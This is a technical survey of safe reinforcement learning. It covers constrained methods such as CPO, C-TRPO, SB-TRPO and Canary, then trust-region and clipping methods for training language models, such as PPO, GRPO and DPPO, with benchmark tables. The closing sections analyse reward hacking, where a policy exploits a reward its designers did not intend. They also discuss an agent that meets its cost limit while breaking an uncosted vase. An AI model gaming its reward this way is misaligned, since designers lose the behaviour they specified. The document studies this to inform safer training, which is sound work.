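The penalty weight in a Lagrangian method is in effect a running sum of past excesses over the cost limit, so it reacts late. It is still small when the cost first passes the limit and still large after the cost has come down, which makes the cost swing back and forth. In 2020 Achiam, Adam Stooke and Pieter Abbeel used a remedy from control engineering, the PID Lagrangian method, which adds two terms to the sum, one for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reports that this reduces the swings and reaches a safe policy sooner.

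Milosevic and colleagues changed the trust region instead. In CPO, the cost limit has no effect until the policy is close to it. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a term to the KL divergence that grows as the cost approaches the limit, so that the trust region contains only safe policies. In the logarithmic version of this term, with a weight of 1 and δ = 0.01, a single update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining margin. Their experiments used a related function. With exact costs, a policy that starts safe would stay safe, but in practice the costs have to be estimated, so the policy can still cross the limit. C-TRPO then takes recovery steps until the cost is down to 80% of the limit, which prevents the policy from crossing back and forth.

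On eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Safety Gym, C-TRPO's final policies met the limit on average, while CPO's did not. C-TRPO also had smaller total violations during training than the other methods with high returns. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) later retested C-TRPO, CPO and a PID method in *CSPO*. Their algorithm, CSPO, is a Lagrangian method that adds a correction during violations. The correction is weaker where a small change in the parameters changes the cost a lot. The table gives the average return and cost near the end of training on the four navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

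| Task | CPO | PID Lagrangian | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | 26.67 / 27.4 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 23.07 / 28.3 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
| PointGoal | 22.58 / 26.9 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 19.34 / 24.8 | 23.79 / 23.7 |
| CarButton | 0.85 / 33.3 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| PointButton | 7.02 / 25.0 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 6.50 / 28.9 | 10.15 / 24.4 |

C-TRPO had a higher cost than CPO on three of these four tasks. C-TRPO did better on the five locomotion tasks, where the cost measures excessive speed, meeting the limit on all of them. A trust region of safe policies evidently helps only as far as the program can estimate which policies are safe. CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, though Belouadah and colleagues chose one of its settings separately for navigation and locomotion.

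Another approach rewards the agent for staying below the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a bonus that levels off, because a bonus that kept growing could teach the agent to avoid its task altogether.

### Zero cost and bad tails

A limit of 25 unsafe steps makes sense for wear and tear but not for collisions with people. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, December 2025) argues that the limit should be zero when failures are catastrophic. CPO works badly with a limit of zero, because almost every update becomes a recovery step that ignores the reward. In the paper's example, the reward lies beyond a state with one dangerous action. The agent could enter that state and avoid the action, but CPO's updates never make it more likely to enter.

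SB-TRPO calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires each update to achieve a fixed share of it (75% in the main experiments). It uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward and has no separate recovery step. With exact calculations and finitely many states and actions, it converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return among policies with that cost.

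The experiments were less conclusive. When the point robot had to reach goals, SB-TRPO did some of the task, earning a return of 2.4, but only 68% of its episodes were free of violations. CPO, also with a limit of zero, completed 86% of episodes without a violation, but its return of −1.5 made it useless for the task. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards in deployment. They also assume that training takes place in simulation, so they give up CPO's original goal of safety during learning.

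Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability of a bad run instead. Their algorithm, Canary, requires that the total cost exceed a level ℓ in at most a fraction p of runs. CPO can handle this requirement if the cost is 1 for a run above ℓ and 0 otherwise, but with p = 0.02 only about two runs in a hundred would then contain any information about the danger. Canary uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost, which every run helps to estimate. By Cantelli's inequality, the requirement holds for any distribution of costs if

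(1/p − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ below ℓ

For p = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below ℓ. About two would be enough if the costs were normally distributed, but they were not. In one task, the mean ended up about six standard deviations below ℓ. If the costs had been normally distributed, roughly one run in a billion would have exceeded ℓ, but about one in 500 did.

Tangri and Calliess trained each algorithm 30 times on each of three tasks. Canary kept the rate of bad runs within 2% in 100%, 87% and 87% of the trainings on the three tasks, compared with 0%, 0% and 7% for CPO. Canary's caution reduced its returns, to 81 against CPO's 203 on the first task and 4.0 against 12.1 on the second. Like Proposition 2, on which it is modeled, Canary's worst-case bound leaves out estimation error and grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. The experiments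 used undiscounted costs, so the bound provides no guarantee for them.

### The dispute over constraints

A limit on expected cost applies to an average, so it does little to prevent rare disasters. A policy that is unsafe at every step of one episode in 40 still meets Safety Gym's limit if the other episodes are safe. Discounting also reduces the weight given to later harm. With γ = 0.995, a collision at step 1,000 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Ray and colleagues point out that constraints can take other forms, such as a limit on the probability of a high total cost or a separate limit for every state. Canary uses the first form, but even a 2% chance per run would be far too high if the bad outcome were a death, and a lower threshold is harder to check because the events are rarer.

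Ray and colleagues defend positive limits, arguing that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing the cost further makes no useful difference. Wagner and colleagues deny this for catastrophic failures. They disagree mostly because they have different costs in mind. A robot could reasonably have a positive limit for battery use and a limit of zero for collisions.

A more basic objection is that rewards that look correct can produce unsafe behavior, and a designer who specifies the reward wrongly may specify the cost wrongly too. Critics conclude that constraints merely move the alignment problem, the problem of getting an agent to act as its user intends, from the reward to the cost. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, the robot's area contains a fragile vase, but hitting it incurs no cost, so a robot could meet the limit in every episode and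 break the vase each time.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn people's intentions from human data, since the techniques that learn a reward function can also learn a cost function. They conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes both easier to learn. Prohibitions may also carry over better between tasks. For example, a reward for assembling one product gives little guidance on assembling another, but a rule against striking people applies to both. They accept that a constraint protects only against the harms its cost function covers. The claim that prohibitions carry over better is plausible, but Ray and colleagues left experiments on transfer between tasks to future work.

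## Clipped policy updates, from robot control to language models

TRPO and CPO multiply the matrix H by many vectors at every update, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. In 2017, John Schulman and four colleagues replaced the KL limit with clipping, which takes less computation. Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), became one of the most popular methods for simulated robots and later the standard one for large language models (LLMs). It keeps TRPO's surrogate but sets no limit on the distance between the old and new policies.

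### What clipping does

For each sampled action, let u = π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the new probability divided by the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

min(u·A, clip(u, 1 − w, 1 + w)·A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of the interval. The width w is often 0.2. If an action has an advantage of 2, raising its probability increases the objective until u reaches 1.2 and the term equals 2.4. After that the term stays flat, so its gradient is zero. For an action with a negative advantage, the term goes flat once u falls below 0.8. If a bad action has become more likely, however, the gradient stays active, so that the next step can correct the mistake.

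This rule removes the incentive to move a ratio outside the interval, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside. PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch of data, and at the first one the new policy still equals the old one, so every ratio is 1. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first step is therefore identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate. Its length depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate, and it can carry a ratio far outside the interval. A zero gradient then doesn't bring the ratio back, and the other samples may push it out further because they keep changing the same network parameters.

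### Where PPO's advantage came from

When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with PPO, the largest probability ratio consistently exceeded the limit of 1 + w, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small compared with the limit of 0.07 that they used for TRPO. They had tuned the settings for each algorithm, so this result describes well-tuned PPO and is not evidence that PPO's objective itself keeps the divergence small.

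They also found nine details in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. The table gives average returns with and without these details, each based on at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
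| PPO without code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping, with code details | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the implementation details to TRPO closed about half of its gap to PPO on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper, and put it well ahead of PPO on Humanoid. On all three tasks, PPO with the details but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no details. Clipping was therefore not the main reason for PPO's higher returns.

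### Every token is an action

In reinforcement learning for language models, the policy is the model. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and each action adds one token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. The reward usually comes once, at the end, from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It uses this comparison to assign the same advantage to every token in the response.

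This training normally uses no discounting. With γ = 1, the factor 1/(1−γ)² in TRPO's bound is infinite, and the guarantee disappears. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a replacement for responses of at most T tokens:

J(π′) ≥ J(π) + G − 2R · T(T−1) · α²

Here G is the improvement that the surrogate predicts, R is the largest absolute reward, and α is the largest TV distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context.

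As in TRPO's proof, an error requires two changes, here at one token and a later one. A response of T tokens has T(T−1)/2 such pairs of tokens, and each adds at most 4Rα² to the penalty.

For T = 1,000 and R = 1, the penalty stays below 1 only if α is below about 0.0007. Qi and colleagues also proved a bound whose penalty is 4R times the TV distance summed over an average response. This bound is better when a few tokens change a lot and the rest hardly change. If all 1,000 tokens change equally, it is stricter, because each distance must stay below 0.00025 to keep the penalty below 1.

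### Why the ratio is a poor measure

Large vocabularies also make the ratio a misleading measure of how much an update changes the policy. Qi and colleagues give the example of an update that raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lowers another's from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO clips the first change because its ratio is 100. It does not clip the second, whose ratio of 0.808 is just inside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, although that change moves about 19 times as much probability.

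Clipping therefore slows the learning of rare tokens and permits large changes to common ones. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability of 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 before clipping removes its gradient. Its method instead calculates how far each token's probability could move if the whole distribution stayed within a chosen divergence of the old policy, and clips there. The resulting clipping interval is wider for rare tokens than for common ones.

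Qi and colleagues' algorithm, DPPO, tests the divergence directly. It drops a token's gradient if the divergence at that position exceeds a limit and the update would move the token's ratio further from 1. Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, which can never exceed the true TV distance. With a limit of 0.15, DPPO would allow the rise to 0.01 and block any further fall from 0.80. Like PPO, however, DPPO works by removing gradients, so it can overshoot its limit.

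To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO did, while training without a trust region collapsed. The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They only needed to block updates that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a below-average reward. These were at most 0.5% of updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed.

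Training stability also depended on which probabilities the trust region was centered on. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. When Qi and colleagues measured divergence from the training software's probabilities instead of those used to generate the data, DPPO collapsed as well. In larger tests with models of up to 30 billion parameters, models trained with DPPO learned competition math faster and reached higher scores than those trained with GRPO.

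### Masks, projections and penalties

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to limits on single tokens. Dropping a token's gradient does not change how far apart the two policies are, so it cannot restore a guarantee that requires them to be close. Their method drops the entire response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a limit.

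The same objection applies to their own method, because dropping a response does not bring the policies closer either. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, their main guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach. The guarantee therefore applies only when the method has no responses to drop. They suggest using the share of accepted responses as a warning sign and recommend keeping it above 70%.

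The tighter bounds are an improvement but still too weak, because they allow errors larger than the maximum reward of 1. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677, and the new bounds are between 4.1 and 8.2, depending on what else is known about the divergence. The experiments used a limit of 0.05 per token, which is 500 times larger. Training was stable at that limit, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The method also rejects longer responses more often. If each token had a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, it would reject about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000.

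When a token's new distribution is too far from the old one, *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces it in the objective with the closest distribution inside the KL limit, instead of clipping or dropping anything. This preserves a gradient, and an extra term pulls the model toward the replacement. With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter model, TROLL raised accuracy on held-out math problems from 64.0% to 69.1%. With another variant of PPO, accuracy ended at 0% with clipping and 70.6% with TROLL.

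*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced DPPO's cutoff with a smooth penalty that weakens an update as the token approaches the limit and reverses it beyond the limit. In all six settings tested, this matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) improved DPPO's test of whether an update would increase the divergence. Where the old and new tests disagreed, 36.9% of the updates kept by the old test increased the divergence, compared with 34.2% of those kept by the new one. The paper calls these updates "unsafe" because they increase the divergence, not because they lead to harmful behavior.

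All these papers favor some form of trust region, but limiting the wrong quantity can be worse than having no limit. In Li and colleagues' tests of Trust Region Masking, PPO's clipping made training less stable than no clipping. Yao and colleagues found that training without a trust region was sometimes among the strongest methods, but its accuracy dropped in three of six settings, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17. Like Qi and colleagues, they conclude that a trust region is still necessary, and they add that its form is crucial.

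The papers disagree about how to measure divergence. DPPO worked about equally well whether it tracked only the sampled token or also the 20 most likely ones. Cai, Guo and colleagues (*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2026) found that tracking the most likely tokens used too much memory and made the limit hard to tune. They compared four divergences and three ways of estimating each, using one 8-billion-parameter model. A KL rule that weights each token by its old probability scored best, averaging 41.5 on math, against 39.0 for DPPO and 27.7 for GRPO. Yao and colleagues got worse results with ordinary KL penalties than with their own.

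Cai and colleagues' winning rule barely restricts rare tokens. For a token with probability 0.01, the only effective limit is a separate cap of 10 on the ratio. This helps a model explore, but it also lets a rare undesirable action become ten times as likely in one update.

The main experiments in all these papers measure training stability and task reward, mostly on math and code, and don't measure safety separately. Qi and colleagues came closest by training a model on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They reported a higher score from the reward model and a win rate of about 80% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges response quality. Neither figure measures how often the model produced harmful responses.

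### Small steps and a fixed reference

Even a perfectly enforced trust region would limit only one update at a time. If a policy's actions follow a normal distribution with variance 1, moving the mean by m gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so a limit of 0.01 allows a move of about 0.14. After 100 such steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1 and the divergence from the starting policy is 100, which is 10,000 times the limit on each step. If the steps went in random directions, the expected divergence would be only 1. A consistent reward keeps pushing the policy in the same direction, so many small updates can take a model very far from its starting point.

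Training on human preferences therefore often includes a second, separate device, a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model. The objective becomes

expected reward − β · KL(π′, reference)

The reference is typically the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a trust region, the reference does not move with each update. Becker and colleagues stress this difference, noting that TROLL limits only the distance from the previous policy.

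A moderate change in β, the weight on the reference penalty, can determine whether reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, stays rare or becomes dominant. Suppose the reference model produces a certain exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. Always using the exploit would give a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be 1.38, more than the exploit's reward, and the best policy uses the exploit in only about 2% of responses. With β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.69, and the best policy uses the exploit in 99.8% of responses.

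The penalty can also suppress real improvements. A correct solution that the reference model finds once in a million attempts incurs the same penalty as an equally rare exploit, so a β high enough to suppress the exploit also suppresses the solution. This gives engineers a reason to drop the penalty when a program can check the answers, as Cai and colleagues did for every method they compared. Their results, like the other comparisons of step limits, therefore give no direct evidence of how well a reference penalty restrains reward hacking in practice.
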